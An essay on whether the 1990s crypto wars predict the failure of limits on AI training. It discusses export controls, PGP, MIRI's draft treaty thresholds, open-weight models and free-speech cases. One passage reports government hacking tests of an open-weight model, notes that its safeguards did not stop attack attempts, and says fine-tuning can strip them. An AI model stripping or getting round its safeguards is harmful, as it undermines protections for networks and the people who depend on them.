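# What the 1990s crypto wars teach about restricting AI training on ordinary computers

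## The encryption dispute and the argument drawn from it

The crypto wars were a dispute, at its height from 1991 to 2000, over how far the United States government could limit strong encryption. The government relied on export controls, which required a licence to send encryption software abroad, and key escrow, which would have left a copy of each user's decryption key with a third party for authorised government use. By 2000 the government had given up most of the attempt. Opponents of limits on AI training now argue that rules reaching ordinary computers will fail in the same way.

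### What encryption does, and why officials feared it

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. An outsider must either find a flaw in the scrambling method or try one key after another. Each additional binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer could try them all in days. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. Strong encryption is encryption that a well-funded attacker cannot break by trying every key.

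That definition leaves out flaws in the encryption method itself. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for eavesdropping and code-breaking, said that leading AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The news does not change the history of the 1990s controls, which targeted key length and the spread of software, but it does mean that a method can be called "strong" only as of a given date.

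For most of the twentieth century, soldiers and diplomats were almost the only users of serious encryption, and governments employed most of the people who understood it. Intelligence agencies could listen to much foreign traffic, and police with a warrant could tap a suspect's telephone. Cheap encryption in commercial products threatened both abilities. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, the advisory arm of the US national academies, accepted the police's complaint that investigators who cannot read criminals' messages and files will lose some cases. But it also pointed out that encryption prevents crime and supports national security by protecting trade secrets from thieves and protecting banks, power grids and telephone networks from intruders. No one could remove the criminal uses and keep the protective ones, since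 both rely on the same scrambling.

General-purpose computers made encryption harder to control. They can run any program that their memory and speed allow. Laptops and phones are general-purpose computers, and graphics cards largely are. A customs officer could find a 1940s cipher machine in a crate, but an encryption program is a list of arithmetic steps that an ordinary laptop can run. Once the method is public, a person who wants to encrypt needs no special hardware that a government could withhold.

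### A short timeline

- 1976: Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Earlier methods required them to share a key beforehand.
- 1979: The NSA opened talks with universities. It had already tried to stop public funding for cryptography research and had warned that a scientific symposium would break arms-export law. As Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recounts, the talks produced agreement on a limited security review of research.
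- 1991: PGP, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program for personal computers, spread over the internet.
- 1993: The government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones with key escrow built in. It was defunct by 1996.
- 1996: The National Research Council advised against any law barring encryption inside the United States, and in favour of relaxing export controls step by step. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the list of munitions and put the Commerce Department in charge of it.
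- 1998: The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting states coordinate their controls, still covered strong encryption but exempted shorter keys.
- 2000: The European Union abolished its internal controls, and the Clinton administration then freed most exports to EU members and several other Western countries. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) describes the whole retreat as incremental.

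The 1996 committee argued that widespread use of cryptography was inevitable in the long run because cryptography was useful and "very difficult for governments to control". Critics of AI limits still repeat this argument. Yet the committee wanted to keep some export controls, even though it expected to lose them eventually, partly to give the intelligence agencies time to adjust.

Something like the old controls may return, this time because of AI. In December 2026, sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering rules on AI-backed code-breaking research, including rules that would require security clearances for people in the industry and let the agency see any significant finding first. The clearances, if imposed, would be the most stringent US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, according to the Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions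 on AI code-breaking work*.

### How AI training comes in

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that computers adjust step by step during training until the model performs well. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it requires. A training threshold is a FLOP total above which a run is subject to reporting, monitoring or a ban.

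The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that expects superhuman AI, if built with anything like present methods, to wipe out humanity. It wants an enforced international halt to the training of more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from November 2025, would forbid every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance notice and the written approval of American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are tight, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what the treaty would allow.

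Inspectors cannot tell from outside a building what the computers inside are calculating, so the draft also bars anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a specialised data-centre processor made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, which comes to 10^22 in a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone who stays under the hardware limit is therefore unlikely to complete a training run of the forbidden size. Households fall far below the hardware limit, as the drafters intended. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

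The drafters want to limit ability, and FLOP are only a proxy for it. They chose FLOP because operations are easy to count, while nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. But better methods and data produce more ability from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues take the historical rate of improvement to be a factor of three a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^23 next year and 10^22 in a little over four years. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more capable models every year. To hold ability steady, the authorities would have to ratchet the threshold, meaning keep lowering it.

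The draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately where delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, approved it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a similar emergency procedure and also says the limits are expected to change over time.

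The hardware limit has to shrink at the same pace. It would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, about two after two years, a little over half an H100 after three years, and a fifth of an H100 after four, which is within the range MIRI gives for ordinary PCs.

The figure of four years is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The drafters call their numbers guesses, and they set the thresholds low enough to leave some slack, so governments might not have to start lowering them immediately. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress at the usual rate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives almost the same trend, with the necessary computation halving about every eight months, but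 this is not independent confirmation because both papers rely on the same 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues.

Unless something interrupts the trend, Scher and colleagues at MIRI write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that anyone could monitor such machines, and they think it would be wrong to try. They propose to stop the trend by restricting research into cheaper training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading a training run over scattered machines, rather than by controlling home computers. The encryption precedent already applies to this proposal to some extent, because the US government also tried to hold back the spread of technical knowledge.

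### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. A determined government tried to limit what encryption people could have and run.
2. It failed because people can copy software freely, run it on any computer and put it to many legitimate uses.
3. AI training shares these features once ordinary machines suffice for it.
4. Limits on AI training will therefore fail too.

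The comparison predates today's language models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware and have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and it listed the export rules on cryptography among the precedents for poor regulation. The security engineer Alec Muffett makes the comparison more bluntly in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a blog post that attacks an article of the same title on the legal site Lawfare. He expects laws that cap the computing power people may have at home, and he calls the Lawfare proposals a return to "Cryptowars 1.0 thinking". Woodward and Rogoyski apply the lesson to export controls on AI, especially on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the main case for governing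 AI through its hardware, and also warns about the risks of doing so badly. Supporters of this approach cite precedents other than cryptography. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens AI chips to the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction, whose export states already restrict, and MIRI models its treaty on nuclear and chemical arms agreements. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes neither side. It grants that chips are easier to regulate than "infinitely replicable software" because they are physical goods, but complains that American chip controls grew in about two years from a narrow list of products into a plan covering large data centres everywhere.

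The second step of the argument says the controls failed because software is easy to copy. Vermeer, whose study for the research organisation RAND compares AI with four earlier technologies, agrees that officials found software and knowledge very hard to contain, but he gives at least as much weight to politics. In his account, the controls worked tolerably well while the NSA had the agreement of universities and companies, and failed after that agreement lapsed and American firms began losing sales to foreign competitors. The two explanations are compatible, since easy copying helps people evade controls and commercial losses make the controls harder to enforce. They lead to different forecasts, though. If copying alone defeated the controls, then controls on any technology that people can copy will fail in the same way. If the controls failed only because business also turned against them,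 the forecast for AI depends on who would lose money from a limit on training, and how much.

The third step depends on a condition, "once ordinary machines suffice", that does not hold at the frontier today. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues rely on this when they call their scheme verifiable. Vermeer makes the same distinction. He thinks parts of the nuclear model may fit where AI needs substantial resources and physical assets that governments can monitor. If people could easily create dangerous models on general-purpose hardware, he warns, effective control may not be possible and aggressive attempts at it might do harm.

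Even on ordinary machines, the comparison with encryption is incomplete, because training takes a great deal of computation as well as software. A copy of PGP was all anyone needed to encrypt messages, and each message took very little computation, whereas someone with a copy of a training program still has to supply the hardware, electricity and time for the 10^22 or 10^24 operations. A finished model, however, is a file that can be copied as PGP was. MIRI's draft concedes this, calling it infeasible to stop people from using open-weight models already in circulation but feasible to stop them from modifying those models through large amounts of further training.

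### Three kinds of control

The conclusion speaks of "limits" in general, and the word covers controls that work in quite different ways.

A control on publishing forbids people to pass on code or knowledge. The export rules on encryption software were controls of this kind. In AI, a ban on releasing model weights would be another, and MIRI's restrictions on research also belong here. The enforcer has to prevent copying, and one leak can undo years of success because nobody can recall a file once strangers have it.

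A control on the device restricts what the buyer's machine will do and leaves publication alone. The Clipper chip is the standard example, and MIRI hopes for comparable tamper-resistant mechanisms on AI chips that would let inspectors see what the chips are doing. Such a control works only if manufacturers build it in, owners cannot remove it, and buyers cannot get an equally good machine without it.

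A control on scale lets people have the code and the machine but limits how much computation they may use for one task. MIRI's limits of 10^24 FLOP and 16 H100s are controls of this kind. The enforcer has to find something large, such as a data centre, a bulk purchase of chips or an unusual electricity bill. The crypto wars offer no close precedent, because encrypting a message takes too little computation to ration. Officials did set numerical limits on key length, but key length is a property of the software that a programmer could change by editing a line.

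The US government has since tried a control that fits none of these descriptions. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and international access to the more widely used one returned only on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a shift from controlling things to controlling relationships. The order took effect within days because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled and users had never held copies, so an order to one company affected every user. The government has no comparable way to stop someone from training a model on a computer at home.

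The 1990s record therefore bears directly on controls over publishing and devices, and much less on controls over scale. But a limit on scale can lead to the other controls if its threshold keeps being lowered. While the threshold is thousands of chips, or even 16, inspectors can look for hardware that few private people own. Once it falls to the capacity of a gaming PC, millions of homes have the relevant hardware, and inspectors can't tell by counting chips whether someone is running forbidden training or playing a video game. To keep enforcing the limit, a government would have to change what PCs can do or keep training software from their owners, and the United States tried both with encryption.

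## Controlling software and knowledge that anyone can copy

The United States tried to keep encryption software out of foreign hands through its law on arms exports. Until the end of 1996, nearly all encryption, including programs on floppy disks, was on the United States Munitions List, the register of military goods that nobody may export without the State Department's permission.

### Licences for software

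The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for Congress last updated in January 2001, describes the licensing procedure. A company had to register with the State Department as an arms exporter and then apply for a licence. The NSA advised the department on how sensitive the product was and who would use it. The department generally allowed exports of commercial products with short keys, and it allowed some stronger ones for banks and for foreign subsidiaries under American control. A company could ask the department to transfer its product to the Commerce Department, which had milder rules, but no court could review a decision to treat the product as a munition. Showing that a foreign competitor already sold an equally strong product did not help, because the arms law did not require officials to consider foreign supply.

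US export rules treated disclosing encryption software or technical data to a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States, so in principle an American could need a licence to discuss new work at a domestic conference that foreigners attended. No law limited the encryption Americans could use at home. But the computer industry complained that it was not practical to build one product for the home market and another for abroad, so export limits also restricted the strength of the encryption Americans could buy.

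President Clinton's order of 15 November 1996 moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department. On 30 December, the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) took all encryption products except military designs off the munitions list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put them under Commerce's control the same day. Exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada. Weak mass-market software could be released from these controls after a single review, which could take as little as seven days. Companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the original text got easier terms. Officials decided everything else case by case, and the Justice Department gained a vote.

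Officials clearly had copying in mind when they wrote the 1996 rule. Other software was free of the export regulations once it was publicly available, but encryption software stayed under them. Officials reasoned that encryption software can scramble data on a computer, whatever ideas it may also express. Clinton declared that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and he exempted encryption from the usual procedure for lifting controls on goods that foreigners already sell. Yet the Bureau required a licence to export source code, the form in which programmers write and read a program, on a disk but not printed in a book.

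On 14 January 2000 the government gave up most of this. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any key length to any private buyer after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Anyone who published free source code only had to e-mail the Bureau the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. The code needed no review, and posting it where someone in an embargoed country might download it did not count as knowingly exporting it there.

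According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still required a review before sale, reports afterwards, and a licence for strong encryption going to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". So officials kept controlling transactions with an identifiable seller and buyer, but stopped trying to control code that anyone could post.

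### PGP

By then the government had almost nine years' experience of code that anyone could post. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace campaigner in Boulder, Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) to bring public-key cryptography to home computers. Early in 1991, an anti-terrorism bill in the Senate included a clause urging communications companies to ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages. Zimmermann feared that a ban on strong encryption would follow, so he rushed to release his program. In June he gave it to friends, who posted it on computer bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and people abroad soon had copies. He had not sold or shipped any copies, or asked for a licence.

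The cipher in the first version, which Zimmermann had designed himself, turned out to be weak. Volunteers in several countries helped him replace it with IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, and in September 1992 they released version 2.0 from outside the United States. So foreigners were already improving the program, as well as using it, before any American official had acted. Americans could legally import the better version.

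The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors put evidence before a grand jury in San Jose, California. They had to decide whether someone who makes a program available on a network that foreigners can reach has exported a munition. They also had to connect Zimmermann to the act, because other people had uploaded PGP. In January 1996, after almost three years, they closed the case without charges and without giving a reason, so no court ruled on whether making the program available in this way counted as export. The investigation put Zimmermann at risk of prosecution but did not stop the copies from spreading. While it was under way, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began distributing PGP free to people who declared that they were in the United States or Canada, and those versions also leaked abroad.

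In 1995 MIT Press published the full source code of PGP as a printed volume, which it could sell abroad like any other book. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of version 5.0 in a form designed for scanning, and supporters carried the books to Europe. More than seventy volunteers there spent over a thousand hours scanning the pages and correcting errors, and they released a working international version that summer. The 1996 rule allowed this. The Bureau of Export Administration had reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan, but it did not use that right against the PGP books. The scanning and correcting amounted to about six months' work for one person, which is a fair measure of the effort that determined people needed to get round the export control.

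### Counting foreign products

Researchers counted foreign products to estimate how much encryption people abroad could get without American help. For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) took over a database that one of their groups had kept since 1993. They asked for information on specialist mailing lists and newsgroups, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. By May 1999 they had 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain had the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 of the products offered ciphers stronger than the ageing American standard.

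Baltimore Technologies, an Anglo-Irish company, sold a program for people who had the weakened export version of an American web browser. The program rerouted the browser's traffic through its own software, which used 128-bit keys. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, held half the European market for internet banking software by 1998, according to an advisory committee to the US government. Brokat had broken into that market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers.

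Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the export rules, paid for part of the survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company in 1997. The count is probably sound, since anyone could check the published list. But a count of 805 products is weak evidence of how many people used them. About a fifth were confirmed as strong. The team bought or downloaded only some of the products to judge their quality, which it found comparable on average to that of American products. Hoffman and colleagues also quote a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be weaker than advertised.

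*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise when American and British officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, appealed to the 250,000 readers of his blog and newsletter, which brought the list to about 600 products. The team found the rest through Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. The final list had 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the non-US products, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source, meaning that anyone could read and reuse the code.

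The survey describes how easily encryption products move between countries. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, other people continued developing its source code, and the survey lists successors in France, Germany and Tanzania. Silent Circle, a company that sells encrypted calling, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland the same year.

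Schneier and colleagues read the 1999 survey as proof that export controls "did nothing to reduce" the worldwide availability of encryption. A count of products cannot prove that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. Hoffman's team was more careful and left the effects of regulation to later economic research. The 2016 figures are even weaker evidence about the export rules, which had mostly been gone for sixteen years. Both surveys do support the narrower claim that a government that controls only its own companies cannot keep encryption from someone willing to look for it. Vermeer largely agrees. He thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption in general, but that the motivated users who most worried the intelligence agencies got it anyway.

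### Holding back research

The NSA had tried to restrict the ideas before there were any such programs to control. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, warning that a planned symposium on cryptography could break the arms regulations. He signed the letter as a private member of the IEEE, and the agency denied having prompted him, though Vermeer treats the letter as the agency's own act. The press presented it as harassment of scientists, Congress held hearings, and the symposium went ahead.

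The NSA's 1979 talks with the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education led to a milder arrangement. Authors would send cryptography papers to the agency before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Vermeer counts this as a success because the two sides agreed on the review's purpose and limits. The success was modest, though, because reviewing new papers could not take back the central ideas of public-key cryptography, which had been in print since 1976, and Zimmermann built PGP from published work.

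Even perfect secrecy might not have kept the ideas from the public for long. Staff at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept this secret until 1997. But Diffie and Hellman independently reached the same idea in California, and it became public about six years after GCHQ's staff first had it.

MIRI's draft treaty would attempt something similar by restricting AI research, which is the closest parallel to the crypto wars. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. An international office would sort the restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. The ban would cover funding, supervising, teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with publication and funding, where the NSA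 first applied pressure in the 1970s.

The draft cites the arms regulations as a precedent because the government used them until 1996 to prevent the wider private development and use of cryptography. This is a strange choice, since by 1996 PGP had been in circulation for five years and the surveyors had been finding foreign products since 1993. The draft's other examples are stronger, especially the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

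The treaty would have several advantages that the NSA lacked. It would bind China as well as the United States, whereas the US government had little power over German or Swiss cryptographers in the 1990s. It would carry penalties, and inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. There may also be few enough people to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier work, although about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge.

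Inspectors could also check the computation that AI research uses. Under the draft, training runs large enough to need the inspectors' approval would have to use approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would itself be evidence of forbidden research. The NSA had nothing comparable to inspect, because cryptographers could work with a pencil and an ordinary computer. Nobody would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, and researchers can try out many ideas at that size. But a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one, and someone who could not legally test it at scale would often not know whether it would work there.

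But the ban shares the weakness that defeated secrecy in cryptography, because a single publication could undo it. It would have to hold for decades against every researcher who might find a better method, and any who found one could release it as Zimmermann's friends released PGP. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is hard when the know-how is already spread across private companies. Their count of researchers also assumes that people do the research. In August 2025 they judged that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance the field much by themselves, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. Inspectors who interview a few thousand people could miss research that a copied model does on someone's servers.

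Vermeer compares AI with genetics to suggest when scientists will accept restraint. In the 1970s biologists paused certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had agreed on safety rules. The pause held worldwide. The field was small, its members agreed that the risks were real, and the questions were mostly technical. Restraint failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. His work violated Chinese regulations, and other researchers had known about it and not stopped him. Vermeer thinks a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, and he points out that many signers of a 2023 call for one promptly ignored it. He allows that a serious accident could change this.

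### What a copy of an AI model contains

Much of AI can be copied as easily as PGP could. Anyone can download training programs, and thousands of papers explain the methods. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker note in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that researchers developed the deep neural network, the basic design of today's models, between the 1960s and the 1980s. When a control applies to publishing, open-weight models are the closest counterpart to copied encryption software.

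The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, a common degree of compression, the file would be about 1.4 terabytes. It would fit on a hard drive from an ordinary shop, and a household with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could download it in about 31 hours.

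The file contains real abilities, some of them dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint assessment of K3's hacking skills by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. In another test, using 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. K3 was well behind, but it could sometimes complete an attack on a weakly defended network, and its built-in safeguards did not stop it from trying. Anyone who holds the weights can remove such safeguards with further training.

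PGP's users could do everything with their copy that Zimmermann could do with his, but K3's users can't do everything its developer can. The simplest reason is that K3 is too big for their computers. To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in fast memory, and K3's 1.4 terabytes would fill more than forty of the best gaming cards. That also exceeds the combined memory of 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. People can rent bigger machines, and many smaller open-weight models do run at home, but the strongest open models are harder to run than to copy.

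A copy of a model's weights also lacks most of what its owner would need to train a better model. The weights do not record which experiments failed or how the engineers kept thousands of chips working together. The owner would also need computing power. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual scale for frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and draws as much power as a small city. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski add that money alone does not buy the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how.

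The comparison with PGP does not hold for training. A foreign programmer with the PGP source code could write a better PGP, and volunteers did so within fifteen months. Someone with the weights of K3 can adapt it to a new language or purpose, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate costs a few million dollars or less, but adapting it will not produce the next frontier model. Their comparison of countries supports this. Surveyors found encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, while all fifty of the top-ranked AI models in 2026 came from the United States and China, which together control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because a list of the top fifty excludes more than a list of everything for sale, but the gap is very large.

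Copying does transfer some of the means to train, however. A finished model can produce training material for another one. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained six smaller models, some of them small enough for a home computer, on examples written by its R1 model. This can work even if the first model's weights are never released. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that an attacker can train an imitation on the answers a closed model gives its users. Published methods also keep making old abilities cheaper to reproduce. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a developer in 2026 could reproduce for under ten million dollars what had cost tens of millions three years earlier, and they conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

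### Controlling things instead of files

Governments controlled nuclear weapons mainly through physical things that they could find and count, such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles. They also guarded the scientific secrets, and Vermeer thinks they were right to, but when a secret got out the loss was permanent, and a country with enough money and scientists could rediscover it without spying. Of the four technologies he studies, encryption is the only one for which he finds no physical asset that governments could control. He therefore advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends substantially on stopping the distribution of software or model weights.

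Woodward and Rogoyski point out that experts also take their knowledge abroad when they move to whichever country offers the best pay and machines. They advise governments without frontier AI companies of their own to keep copies of lawfully obtained models, and machines to run them, in case Washington or Beijing later cuts off the supply. A government that did this would still have its models if the download sites closed, so a late ban on open weights could achieve little.

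American officials seem to have drawn a similar conclusion when they first put model weights under export control in January 2025. The rule covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only those above a very high threshold of training computation. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect. As with encryption in 2000, the government had targeted known companies holding something that others did not yet have. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models worked because Anthropic was in that position.

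Whether AI training has the physical asset that encryption lacked depends on the chips. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI has no distinctive hardware or software that a government could restrict without also hampering ordinary computing. This seems right for software but too strong for the chips in today's data centres. Scher and colleagues name features that distinguish those chips from, say, a phone's processor: very large amounts of high-speed memory, and circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers. The objection is stronger for less powerful chips, such as those in recent gaming cards. These cards use similar multiplying circuits to sharpen the picture, and millions of people bought them to play games.

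## Whether free-speech law protects code and training

While PGP was spreading, three Americans who wanted to publish encryption code sued the US government. They argued that the export rules violated the First Amendment, which stops the government from restricting freedom of speech. The judges decided much less than people often claim when they cite these cases as proof that code is speech and that governments therefore cannot restrict it. The rulings bear more on publishing AI research than on training a model.

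### Three lawsuits over encryption code

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer from San Diego, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included the source code of several ciphers. Officials replied within three weeks that the book was in the public domain and needed no licence from them. Karn then asked about the same code on disk. The *Amended Complaint* in his lawsuit describes a two-disk set, advertised on the book's last page, that contained all the code printed on pages 456 to 570. The State Department (1995) classed his disk as a "defense article", meaning a munition.

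Karn sued. The government's lawyers argued that a disk made encryption materially easier and more reliable than a printed page, while Karn's lawyers answered that the book's explanations were more useful to a foreigner than the code. Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all of Karn's claims in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). While Karn was appealing, President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the government could allow the book and forbid the disk.

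Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he wanted to publish as a paper, as source code filling fewer than four printed pages, and as instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and exempted the paper only after he sued. Snuffle was partly a protest against rules that controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that is hard to reverse. Bernstein wanted to show how easily someone could build a cipher from a hash function. The code he submitted left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

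In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The export rules were therefore a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once an application had gone to the President, and no court could review their decision.

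Even this ruling was narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," Fletcher wrote, and she offered no opinion on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a machine runs. Her reasoning also suggests that a licensing scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick review by a judge might have survived. Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought most people want encryption code for what it does. He considered exporting it closer to conduct, like supplying a tool, than to speech.

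The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and in April the court returned the case to the trial judge. Bernstein complained that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the judge who had earlier ruled in his favour ended the case in July 2003 by holding that he lacked standing, the legal right to bring it.

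Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he needed a licence for four of his five programs. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled code. The trial judge held that the First Amendment did not protect such code, because its purpose was to make a computer do something.

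In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed that decision. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They added that courts must consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh the protection. They did not decide which side should win. The government had changed its rules after the hearing, so they sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new ones.

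### What the judges left open

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in court, says it helped establish the principle that "code is speech". *Junger* supports this for published source code. But no appeals ruling against the export rules survived, the Supreme Court never took up the question, and even the judges who protected source code let the government consider what the code does.

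Publishing a program is also different from running one. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish encryption source code. They did not need to claim a right to run encryption programs on their own computers, because no US law restricted the encryption Americans could use within the country. Their cases therefore provide very little guidance on whether someone has a free-speech right to run a program, which is what training a model amounts to.

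The lawsuits also did not stop the controls quickly. Bernstein sued in February 1995. In 1997 a judge ordered the Commerce Department to stop enforcing the rules against him, but the courts suspended her order while the government appealed. The government also rewrote the rules twice during the litigation, in 1996 and 2000, and each time the courts had to start again with the new text. Officials may have relaxed the rules in 2000 partly because they feared losing the rehearing, but companies were demanding the same change, and we cannot tell from the timing alone how much the case mattered.

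### Publishing methods and weights

Free-speech law probably gives an AI developer the most protection for publishing a training method and the least for training a new model. Releasing a model's weights and selling access to a model on the developer's own servers probably fall in between.

A paper or program that explains a cheaper way to train a model closely resembles what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. Fletcher wrote that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from encryption products, would appear to "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". MIRI's proposed ban on publishing certain AI research is intended to stop the flow of scientific ideas.

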